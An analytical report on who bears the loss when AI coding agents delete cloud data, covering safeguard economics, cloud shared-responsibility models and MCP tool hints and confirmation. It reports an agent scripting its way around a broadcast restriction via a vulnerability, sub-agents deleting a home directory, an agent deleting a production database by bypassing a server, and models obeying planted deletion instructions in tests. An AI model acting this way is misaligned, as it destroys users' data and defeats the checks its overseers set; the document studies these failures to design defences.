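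The participants all had university degrees, worked alone and read a one-paragraph account of each case. A real jury would hear evidence and arguments from both sides and discuss the case, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts. The tendency to blame the software instead of its maker is more likely to carry over to real juries.

### Why each company gains when the other protects

These rules leave the cloud host and the agent builder with little of the loss. In the earlier example, a host's customers lose $1 million a year, soft delete costs the host $150,000, and a harness check costs the agent builder $300,000. Suppose these costs include sales lost because the safeguard makes each company's product slower or more awkward, and that each company loses five cents, through refunds and departing customers, for every dollar that customers lose.

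The two companies now face a game in which each decides separately whether to protect. The table shows the yearly results.

| Who protects | Cost to host | Cost to agent builder | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Host only | $160,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent builder only | $25,000 | $325,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $155,000 | $305,000 | $100,000 |

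The host saves $25,000 if the agent builder adds its check, and the agent builder saves $40,000 if the host adds soft delete. But each company does better by not adding its own safeguard, whatever the other does, so probably neither will add one and customers will bear the full $1 million. Economists call such a harm an *externality* because it falls on people other than those whose decision causes it.

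A deal between the two companies wouldn't solve this, because their combined costs are lowest when neither adds safeguards. The customers would have to pay the host to add them, and transaction costs usually prevent such a deal.

Each company would add its safeguard if it bore enough of the loss. The host would add soft delete if it lost more than about 19 cents for each dollar its customers lost. The agent builder would need to lose more than 60 cents per dollar before it added the check, even if the host had no soft delete. A contractual cap keeps the builder's share far below that level. If the builder paid $120 for each of the 20 losses expected in a year, the total would be $2,400, less than one percent of the cost of the check.

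Greater liability could also lead to a standoff. Suppose the harness check cost only $120,000 and each company bore 25 cents per dollar of loss. Each would then add its safeguard only if it expected the other not to. The host would pay $200,000 if it acted alone and $125,000 if only the agent builder acted. The agent builder would pay $245,000 if it acted alone and $50,000 if only the host acted. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and customers remain unprotected while they do. Giving one of them a clear duty would end the standoff, and in this example it should be the host because soft delete prevents more of the loss.

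### What agent builders report

Some agent builders describe making the choice the game predicts. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents, then surveyed 80 practitioners. Interviewees said teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they knew the risks. One said that everyone knew it was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

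The interviewees also described failures. In one, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages, and eventually found a vulnerability that let it broadcast them. In another, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

Builders seem to know the remedies. In the survey, 80.8 percent of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, restricting access or requiring human authorisation.

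How teams measure progress may be part of the explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that teams increasingly use evaluation to guide development, yet 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy measure of whether an agent's output was good. Existing tests mostly check whether the code works. If a safeguard stops an agent from finishing a task, the agent's score falls immediately, but the results are unlikely to show a deletion that the safeguard prevented.

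The study doesn't establish how often teams leave out safeguards. The accounts are self-reported, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. It also didn't cover tool providers, so it is evidence only about agent builders.

### Reputation and competition

Bad publicity can make a company bear more of the loss than its contract requires. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway broadened its delayed-deletion policy after Crane's post spread. In the game, enough damage to the host's reputation could raise its share of the loss above 19 cents per dollar, making soft delete the profitable choice.

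But publicity is unreliable because it favours customers with a large audience and works best when people can tell who was at fault. When an agent deletes a database, the host can blame the agent, the agent builder can blame the model, and both can blame the customer. Agent builders may not know the cause either. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that an update by the model developer could make their whole system worse even when they had changed nothing themselves.

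Competition can improve safeguards when customers can compare them. A business buying hosting can ask how long deleted data remains recoverable and test the answer before signing up. It can't easily test how often an agent will choose the wrong storage volume, but it will soon notice how often the agent stops to ask questions. Competition among agent builders may therefore favour asking fewer questions over preventing rare mistakes.

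Some safeguards avoid this conflict by reducing friction. Anthropic's classifier, for example, replaces many permission prompts, so users get some protection with fewer interruptions. Soft delete adds no step for most customers, yet Railway applied it to API deletions only after the PocketOS incident. Even a cheap, convenient safeguard may not be added until someone suffers a public loss.

### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

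A provider that expected to pay for agents' mistakes could also protect itself by excluding agents. *Delegation Rights* examines this with an economic model of a user, an agent company and a platform, such as a shop or social network. If the platform can exclude agents at will, users and agent companies invest less in making agents work there, because the platform could shut them out later. If users can bring in any agent, the agent company invests too little in safety, because others bear part of the harm.

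The paper proposes a middle course in which a platform must admit an agent if the user has authorised it and it meets published standards. The standards would cover areas such as logging, traffic limits and the user's ability to withdraw permission. High-risk actions, including deleting important data, would need separate confirmation. The platform could still refuse agents that did not meet the standards.

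*Delegation Rights* warns that platforms could use safety requirements to raise rivals' costs or protect their own assistants and advertising. This concern is relevant to disputes such as Amazon's with Perplexity. The paper suggests that platforms give and log technical reasons for refusing an agent, and that independent auditors assess agents that a platform competes with. Railway may have such a conflict of interest because it offers its own agent. Soft delete doesn't raise the same concern because it applies equally to Railway's agent, rivals' agents and humans.

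The paper also suggests how to divide responsibility. The right-hand column applies its division to the PocketOS case.

| Party | Main responsibilities | Application to PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent company | Actions outside the authorised scope, unsafe automation, missing logs | Anysphere, for a deletion nobody requested |
| Platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, careless authentication or interface security | Railway, if its broad tokens counted as careless |
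| Account holder | Malicious or fraudulent use, knowingly overriding required warnings | PocketOS, only if it had overridden such a warning |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, outdated standards | Nobody, because no such scheme existed |

This would move much of the loss away from the customer, who bears it under current contracts. But the paper bases the division on a principle rather than deriving it from its model. The principle is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which is close to the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. The platform's list of duties doesn't include keeping deleted data recoverable, although the same principle would support adding it.

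## Cloud computing's shared responsibility as a precedent

Vercel's revised terms use the phrase "shared responsibility", which cloud providers have long used to tell customers which security work they must do themselves. Several organisations have now adapted the idea for AI agents. In the cloud, it works well for jobs such as maintaining servers. It has worked less well for protections that customers have to remember to switch on, which include many safeguards against mistaken deletion.

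### A line that moves, except for access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning what they put there and how they configure it. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, exactly how responsibilities are divided depends on the service.

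If a firm rents a virtual machine from AWS and installs its own database, AWS maintains the hardware, and the firm has to patch the operating system and the database and configure the firewall. If the firm uses a managed service such as DynamoDB, a database that AWS operates, AWS also takes responsibility for the operating system and the platform. With finished software, such as online email, the provider runs almost everything. But under Microsoft's similar model, the customer is always responsible for data, endpoints (the devices people connect with), accounts and access management.

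Most of what went wrong with PocketOS's token was a matter of access management. Under shared responsibility, who handles patching depends on the type of service, but the customer is responsible for a deletion made with a valid credential whether it rents a bare machine or a finished product. Abdelwahab's reply that PocketOS had used the broadest kind of token follows this logic.

AWS also groups security controls by who has to act. Customers inherit some controls entirely from AWS, such as the physical protection of a data centre. Other controls are shared. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, and customers patch their own operating systems. Customers alone are responsible for the rest.

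This grouping is more useful for deletion than the line itself, because a provider can move a safeguard from one group to another. Railway's customers now inherit the 48-hour delay without doing anything. If Railway had made the delay a setting, it would have been a shared control that protected only the customers who turned it on.

### Storage left open to the public

AWS has moved a safeguard in this way before. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, the containers that hold files in its S3 storage service, called buckets, have always been private by default, but customers repeatedly made them public by mistake. In June 2017, the security firm UpGuard found records on about 198 million American voters in a bucket that Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican Party, had left public. The next month, UpGuard reported that a contractor had exposed the records of millions of Verizon customers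 in the same way.

Under the shared responsibility model, these were the customers' failures, since S3 had worked as designed. AWS nevertheless added a setting called Block Public Access in 2018, which overrides permissions that would make a bucket public. It was on by default for buckets created in the web console, but not for those created by scripts and other programs. That December, AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) said that the default would soon cover every new bucket. AWS began the change on 5 April 2023 and had completed it in all regions by 28 April (AWS, 2023).

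S3 now refuses requests to make a new bucket public unless the customer has first removed the block on public access with a separate request, which needs its own permission. Existing buckets didn't change, so websites that depended on them kept working, but any bucket that was already public by mistake stayed public until its owner closed it.

AWS's announcements don't include a count of exposed buckets before or after the change, so we can't tell from them how many leaks it prevented. But AWS, a very large provider, was able to change a default with less than four months' notice. The separate permission, the notice period and the exemption for existing resources would also suit a new default for deletion protection. Soft delete may not need the exemption, since it disrupts few scripts.

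AWS took more than four years to extend the console's default to buckets created by programs. Railway had a similar gap between its dashboard and its API. In Amazon Aurora, deletion protection is on by default for a production database created in the console, but off for one created through the API. Providers have good reason to treat the two differently, since new restrictions are more likely to break a script than to confuse a person. But coding agents mostly use APIs and command lines, so they often get fewer protections.

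### Shared fate and optional recovery

Google Cloud has criticised shared responsibility for leaving customers to handle their share of security alone, even though many don't understand what it requires. Under its alternative, which it calls *shared fate*, the provider should help customers secure their systems with safe defaults, tested configurations and continuing advice. In 2021, Google also started a programme with the insurers Allianz and Munich Re to offer its customers cyber insurance.

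This criticism is fair, and the open buckets support it. But the name "shared fate" overstates the arrangement, because insurance moves part of a customer's loss to an insurer and leaves the provider's liability cap in place. Google would share its customers' fate more fully if it lost a substantial amount of money whenever they did.

Cloud customers have usually been responsible for setting up recovery features. S3 can keep earlier versions of a file, but only if the customer turns on versioning. The customer also has to configure S3's Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting a stored version for a set period. One exception is Google's Cloud Storage, which since 2024 has kept deleted files for seven days by default.

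Cost is one reason to make these features optional. Suppose a firm stores 10 terabytes and deletes or replaces 100 gigabytes a day. A 48-hour recovery period adds about 200 gigabytes, or 2 percent, to its storage, and a seven-day period adds 7 percent. If the firm keeps every old version, after a year they will take up 36.5 terabytes, more than three times its live data. A provider can therefore justify a short recovery period for everyone more easily than unlimited versioning.

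A recovery period also fails if the agent can end it early. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), from the data platform Snowflake, argues that an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, so backups in the same account, under the same roles, are not enough as a last resort. Snowflake sells backups that nobody, including the account's administrator, can alter or delete. The argument holds despite this commercial interest, but such a lock also prevents customers from correcting their own mistakes, such as locking data they later have a legal duty to erase.

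### Versions written for agents

AWS published AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* in November 2025. It sorts agents into four scopes, which it illustrates with an agent that books meetings:

- **Scope 1:** the agent finds free times, and a person books the meeting.
- **Scope 2:** the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves.
- **Scope 3:** a person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval.
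- **Scope 4:** the agent notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet again, and books the meeting without anyone asking.

For each scope, the matrix lists controls that the organisation deploying the agent must put in place. They cover six areas, including identity, logging and limits on what the agent may do. In Scope 2, a person must approve every consequential action, so the approval process is the main protection against a mistaken deletion. In Scope 3, the organisation sets boundaries in advance, monitors the agent and keeps a way to shut it down, though a shutdown switch would not have helped against the single request in the PocketOS case.

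The scopes depend on how much an agent may do and how independently it acts. They don't depend on whether anyone can undo its actions, so an agent that books meetings and one that erases databases can be in the same scope. A shorter page, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, partly makes up for this by telling organisations to build ways to roll back or compensate for an agent's actions. But an organisation can't roll back a deletion unless the service kept the data or somebody copied it.

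In another post, AWS argues that a model cannot reliably enforce limits on its own access. It recommends a "security box", a set of fixed controls outside the agent that every interaction has to pass through. That addresses the weakness of PocketOS's written rules, but the customer again has to make sure nothing bypasses the box.

Microsoft divides AI products into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application connects the model to data and other software, and usage covers what people do with the result. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. At the platform layer, Microsoft's framework mainly addresses harmful inputs and outputs, such as hate speech and attempts to bypass a model's rules. At the application layer, a safety system should also inspect the model's interactions with plugins and data connectors. A destructive tool call would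 pass through the application layer, so under this framework whoever builds the application would be responsible for stopping it.

Microsoft's more practical advice leaves much of the work to the customer. In a guide that accompanies both this model and a separate model for autonomous agents, Microsoft tells customers to design workflows that pause for human approval before high-risk operations, such as changes to a system's configuration. It offers tools for building these workflows. For its agent-building service, Microsoft urges caution in areas where actions are irreversible and makes customers responsible for meeting the laws and safety standards that apply to the agents they create.

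Google's guidance deals most directly with deletion. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*, written for customers who connect agents to its MCP servers, warns that agents can make changes that "might not be reversible". It recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs, and using a deny policy to stop agents from using tools that can change production resources. Google enforces the policy, but the customer has to create it. Customers should also regularly check which tools an agent can use, because a trusted server can add new ones without notice.

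Google says in its guidance that most of its storage products have the necessary recovery features, but that "you are responsible for enabling and configuring data recovery". This is ordinary shared responsibility, and it does not fit easily with shared fate. A customer who connects an agent without reading the guidance may have neither a deny policy nor a backup.

Singapore's framework comes from a government agency, IMDA, rather than a cloud provider. Following it is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA tells organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also prefers access controls on the tool itself to instructions in a prompt.

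Unlike AWS's scopes, IMDA's risk assessment includes reversibility. One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a company that automates business software and uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

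IMDA makes the deploying organisation responsible for preventing destructive actions, and relies mainly on that organisation to demand safeguards from the tool provider. The organisation should ask for API keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the provider doesn't offer them, the organisation should find an alternative or give the agent a less risky task.

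### Duties for one deleted database

All four sets of guidance assign most of the work of preventing a mistaken deletion to the customer, or to an organisation that builds its own agent. But the customer can't do most of this work alone. The table uses the example of an agent deleting a cloud database to separate the customer's part of each duty from the part that only another party can do.

| Duty | Customer's part | Another party's part |
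|---|---|---|
| Limit the credential | Choose the narrowest one and keep broader ones away from the agent | Host: offer a credential that can't delete databases |
| Get approval | Leave approval on and read each request | Agent builder: pause the call and show which database it would delete |
| Check the target | Say clearly which database to delete | Model developer: train the model to look before deleting. Host: provide records of current use |
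| Protect production | Mark the database as production | Host: refuse deletion by every route, and require a separate permission to lift the protection |
| Allow recovery | Restore the data before the period ends | Host: delay erasure and keep the backups |
| Keep a separate copy | Make it and practise restoring it | Host: provide a way to export the data |
| Notice the loss | Read the warning and act on it | Host: send the warning to a person, outside the agent's channel |

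The host appears in six of the seven rows, although the cloud model makes customers responsible for access and data. Several of the host's parts are simple features that it can build once for everyone, so appearing in most rows doesn't mean it should do most of the work. But a customer who follows AWS's or Google's advice perfectly can still fail to prevent an irreversible action if the host doesn't offer a narrow credential or a recovery period.

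### Four parties and six boundaries

The original cloud model divides responsibility between two parties, so it has one boundary. A deletion by an agent involves a customer, a host, an agent builder and a model developer. These four parties form six pairs, so there can be up to six boundaries.

PocketOS had contracts with Railway and Anysphere, and Anysphere presumably had one with Anthropic. The other three pairs among these four companies probably had no contract that covered the deletion. Railway couldn't require Anysphere to make Cursor ask before sending a delete request, and Anysphere couldn't require Railway to keep deleted data. Either could have put conditions in its contract with PocketOS, but PocketOS would then have had to impose them on the other company, whose standard terms it had little power to change.

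IMDA advises organisations to settle duties in their contracts with outside suppliers. A bank can realistically negotiate these terms, but a small firm is better served by IMDA's other suggestion, to give the agent a less risky job if the contract leaves gaps. Open standards can also divide some duties without a contract between every pair of parties, as MCP tries to do, but only for agents that use them.

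The second difference is that one operator generally controls each layer in the cloud model. AWS runs the hardware, and the customer runs the operating system on a rented machine. Microsoft's rule that whoever performs a task is responsible for it works well there. It is much less clear who performs an agent's deletion, since the model chooses it, the harness sends it, the host carries it out and the customer's credential permits it.

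A cloud customer can also expect a bucket's permissions to stay the same until somebody changes them, but an agent's behaviour can change when the model developer releases an update, as some customers found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft (2026) adds that agents chain actions across several systems while no single person approves each step. The customer still sets the agent's permissions, but it is harder to predict how the agent will use them.

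*Why do AI agents complicate shared-responsibility models?*, from NHIMG, an industry group focused on software and agent identities, argues that a provider can't own the business decision to let an agent act. That is true of the decision to connect the agent. But Railway decided when a deletion became final, and it could change that without knowing anything about PocketOS's business.

SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, says the cloud model works because businesses understand their duties and have built the skills to carry them out. The open buckets show that this was never true of every business, even with only one boundary, between provider and customer. With agents, some duties may have no owner because each party thinks another has them. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes the same confusion among firms that manage Microsoft systems for clients, and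 sums it up as "I thought you handled that". Including these firms brings the number of parties to five and the number of boundaries to as many as ten.

The developer of the QGIS server made the same assumption when they left confirmation to clients. Railway's customers could make it too, because someone who saw volume backups in the dashboard and missed the warning in the documentation could reasonably think that Railway was handling backups.

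A host could clarify part of the division of responsibility by including the recovery terms in its reply to a delete request. For example, the reply could include the exact time when the data will become unrecoverable and whether the backups will be deleted too. The harness could then warn the user while the volume can still be restored. For a deletion that takes effect immediately, the host would have to provide this information before the request, in the tool's description or a preview.

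## How the Model Context Protocol divides duties between hosts and servers

A tool provider can state its recovery terms in a tool's description, but this helps only if the agent's software passes them on and somebody acts on them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main standard for passing such descriptions to agents. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The MCP specification could in principle settle who has to ask before an agent deletes something, but it settles less than some of its wording suggests.

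### One tool call, step by step

MCP has three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the model, such as a coding agent or a chat program. Inside the host, a *client* manages the connection to a *server*, which offers tools and carries out calls to them. Confusingly, a cloud host such as Railway is a server in MCP's terms. The agent builder is responsible for the duties of hosts and clients, while the duties of servers fall to the tool provider or to an outsider who has built a server on top of the provider's API.

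Suppose the employee who wants to clear out last month's test storage uses an agent connected to the cloud provider's MCP server. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server can send hints about each tool's behaviour along with its description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the server to tailor this list to the caller's credential, so it can leave out the delete tool if the agent's token doesn't permit deletion.

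The model chooses the delete tool, and the client sends the tool's name and the volume's identifier. Since the release of 28 July 2026, every request must also state what the client can do, such as whether it can relay a question from the server to the user. Clients normally give their name too, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nothing verifies it and that servers shouldn't rely on it for security. A cloud provider therefore can't safely exempt a well-behaved agent product from confirmation, because any program can claim to be that product. The server then either deletes the volume and returns the result or replies that it needs more information first.

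The July release also adds the tool's name to a header in requests sent over the web, and lets a server have the client copy chosen arguments into headers. A gateway between the client and server can therefore refuse every call to a delete tool without reading the rest of the message, though it still doesn't receive the employee's instruction.

### What the capital letters require

The specification uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for those that allow exceptions for good reasons. Servers MUST validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and SHOULD show the tool's inputs before sending the call. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call.

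The server's duties are stricter than the client's, but a server could meet all four and still erase the live volume immediately, because the mistaken request is a single valid call. The recommendation that clients ask for confirmation addresses the mistake directly, but an agent builder with a reason to skip that step can do so and still follow the specification.

One sentence in a list of principles seems stricter: hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification's key words have their special force only in capitals. The sentence is the same in Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 release, and in the current Model Context Protocol draft. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to it for July 2026, so the July release almost certainly has the lower-case wording too.

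The surrounding text supports the weaker reading. In it, the maintainers acknowledge that MCP can't enforce these principles at the protocol level, and say that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications. A customer could still cite the sentence as evidence of good practice, but an agent builder whose product never asks for consent hasn't broken a binding rule. Such a rule would have put every unattended agent in breach, even one that works overnight in a sandbox.

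### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The last column of the table gives examples from a March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
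| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, instead of only adding to it? | Yes | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server's author doesn't specify how a tool behaves, clients should assume that the tool may destroy data and that repeating a call may do further harm.

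None of the hints covers reversibility. A deletion that the customer can undo for 48 hours gets the same label as one that erases the data at once. The problem is worse for email. The blog post advises authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations, and sending a message is additive, so an author could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive although nobody can unsend the message. The personal blog post *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* gives that label to its example tool, which sends automatic messages to other systems. Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive, so careful people can label the same tool differently.

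*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a case in which every call works but the result is still wrong. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. It then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. To avoid this, the agent would have needed to know beforehand whether it could get a quote, hold a seat or cancel a booking. Trofimov and Novikov list the information and controls a tool would have to provide to prevent eight such failures, and find that the standard hints can't fully express any of these requirements.

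The hints don't prevent duplicate payments either. Under the July release, if the connection breaks during a call, the client has to resend the call with a new request number. The client can see from `idempotentHint` that this is risky, but the server can't recognise the repeat unless the tool provider adds its own label for each payment.

### What a hint is worth when nobody trusts the server

A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the protocol requires clients to treat such annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers discussed the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client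 decide how much weight to give it.

A client could accept hints that a tool is destructive from any server, but accept hints that a tool is safe only from servers it trusts. If a server wrongly marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly marks a delete tool as read-only, the user gets no prompt. This rule would add nothing to a client that already applies the cautious defaults, but it would improve the many clients that don't.

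According to the blog post, most clients assume that users trust any server they install. The MUST requirement therefore has little practical effect, because a user can install a server without knowing whether its author labelled the tools correctly.

The maintainers also distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only when true is a contract, and the maintainers want the authorisation layer, the transport or the running system to enforce it. "This tool can destroy data" works as a hint because it prompts the client to ask for confirmation. "Deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours" has to be a contract because, if it is false, a client that relied on it to skip confirmation may lose the data.

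Such a promise in a tool's description may be false. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35 percent, had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. The most common mismatch was a description that advertised functions the code lacked.

### How servers and hosts use the hints

Agents' mistakes matter more as agents make more use of tools that change outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein in which such tools grew from 27 to 65 percent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

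The share of tools with hints varies by sample. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no hints on 58.8 percent of their 2,766 tools. Nearly all the servers were consistent, with 72 having hints on every tool and 122 having none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, about 18 percent. Trofimov and Novikov, who surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers, describe the hints as widely used but coarse.

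Missing hints would do little harm if hosts applied the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and agent-building kits to find out what hosts do.

| Default behaviour | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush |
| Decides from the hints | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Lets a second model decide | 1 | Qwen Code |
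| Has no approval step | 32 | Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n, OpenAI Agents SDK |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts the user for approval unless the hints mark a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. VS Code doesn't prompt for read-only tools. But in 39 of the 41 products, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Yao and colleagues also ran agents built with four of the kits against a delete tool whose only safeguard was its annotation. In 180 cases, the models tried to follow a planted instruction to delete a note, and every deletion succeeded.

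Users rarely choose tools by risk, either. In March 2026, the maintainers knew of no client that let people filter tools by their hints, although *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a Codex setting that blocks an application's destructive tools. The nearest equivalent the maintainers found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on. In that mode, GitHub's server withholds tools that make changes, so the restriction works even if the host doesn't use hints.

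Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications among the 41 products. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, neither the tool nor the application required a person's approval by default. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5 percent. These are shares of possible combinations, with every application counted equally, so they don't show how often real deletions go ahead without approval.

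If every host asked for approval before using any tool without a hint that it was read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that servers had given such a hint, so the 5.4 percent figure is the closest available measure of the hints' accuracy. It probably makes the hints look more accurate than they are, because the share for all 41 products was at least 10.6 percent when Yao and colleagues included tools that their automatic search had missed. Some of those labels may also reflect disagreement over what "destructive" means, as with email.

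The drawback is that users would see more unnecessary prompts, which would worsen approval fatigue. Of the tools that the search wrongly flagged as dangerous, the share that trigger a prompt in the 25 applications would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. Agent builders could reduce these prompts by learning which tools on popular servers are harmless, but tool providers could do it with less effort by labelling their own tools correctly.

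### Pausing a call to ask the user

A server can also ask the user questions itself, through a feature called *elicitation*. Before July 2026, it sent its question while the original call stayed open. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that this was awkward for providers that spread requests over many machines. Supabase, a database provider, said in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this design had made such questions hard to add. It now plans to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

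Under the new method, the server ends the first request with a result marked "input required". The result contains a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", and usually a block of data recording where the server left off. The client shows the user the question, which they can accept, decline or dismiss. The client then resends the original request with the answer and the server's block of data.

This could catch the mistake in the storage example. The server writes the question, so it can include the fact that the volume is in use. The employee who reads the question knows that the job was to delete old test storage.

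The question reaches the employee only if the client can relay it. A server must not send a question that the client hasn't declared it can handle. If the server needs an answer to continue, it must return an error instead, but its author decides whether an answer is needed. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that ask by default, and 130 of them still run when the client can't relay the question. Of these, 100 accept a flag that the model can set instead, and 30 go ahead without one. One of those 30 drops an entire database. Cline and LibreChat neither relay its question nor ask one of their own by default, so a user of either would lose the database without being asked. Körbächer recommends that the server refuse in such cases.

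An answer that comes through the client is also weaker than a check by the service. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the block of data the client returns as if an attacker controlled it. In Körbächer's example, a client changes "step 1" to "step 2" to skip the confirmation, and replaces the three files with a system file. The server can detect these changes by signing the block. It should also tie the block to one user and one request and make it expire. If a deletion must happen only once per approval, the server needs to keep its own record of used approvals.

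But the signature covers only what the server wrote. The client supplies the answer, and the server can't determine whether "confirmed: true" came from the employee, a saved setting or the model. The hidden price in the web shop has the same weakness. A relayed question is still useful against accidents, because an honest host will normally show it to the user.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a stronger method, where the client gives the user a link to the service's own website. The user signs in and answers there, and the service reads the result from its own records. The client's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. Servers MUST use this method for passwords and payment credentials, but they may use the ordinary form to confirm a deletion. The link is safer for confirming the deletion of data that nobody can restore, unless the agent controls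 a browser where the user is already signed in. Safeguards such as a recovery period or a refusal to delete a volume in use don't depend on anyone's answer.

### What remains for each party to decide

| Question | What the protocol settles | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call the tool? | The server must control access | The tool provider offers the scopes, and the customer chooses one |
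| Does a person approve the call? | How a server asks and how a client replies | The agent builder decides whether to ask, and the tool provider whether to refuse without an answer |
| How risky is the tool? | Four hints and their defaults | The tool provider sets the hints, and the agent builder decides whether to use them |
| Can the customer recover the data? | Nothing | The tool provider and the customer |
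| What if the agent calls the service directly? | Nothing | The tool provider, and whoever controls the agent's credentials and network access |

The last row is the PocketOS case, in which the agent bypassed Railway's MCP server. The second row leaves a gap even when both sides are careful. The server can't observe approval given in the host, so if every destructive tool required an answer to its own question, many calls would fail after the user had already approved them. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval. This would spare users a second prompt, but the server would have to trust the declaration, as it does the client's name.

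Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic have joined a group that is reviewing the hints. All five build both hosts and servers, so any new rule would bind them on both sides. The group's charter on the Model Context Protocol site lists six pending proposals. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next release for 30 March 2027. The group's agenda includes the idea of working out some hints when the agent makes a call, instead of fixing them in advance. A delete tool could then give a different warning for last month's test volume than for a volume in use.

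## What it costs a provider to treat agents and humans differently

A delete tool that gives a stronger warning for a volume in use treats every caller the same way. A tool provider could instead vary its safeguards by caller, for example by making agents wait for confirmation but not people or old scripts. The email host in the earlier example would lose $1 million a year by delaying every message but only $50,000 by delaying the ones that agents send. But the host has to identify those messages, and agent builders have little reason to help if identifying their agents slows their product down.

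### How a provider can recognise an agent

| Method | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration, such as a name in the request | The caller's software chose to send that name | Any program can leave the name out or copy another's |
| Traces in the software environment | An agent's software probably started this program | Other programs can inherit or remove the traces |
| Separate credential | The caller holds a credential issued for an agent | The agent finds and uses a person's credential |
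| Signed request | The holder of a particular key signed it | An unsigned request could come from anyone |
| Separate interface | The request came by the agents' route | The agent takes the ordinary route |

Self-declaration takes little effort but misses some agents. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has its software library add the name of the agent product to each request. In June 2026, more than a third of the traffic it attributed to agents came from products it could only label "unknown". The figures also leave out agents that gave no sign of being agents.

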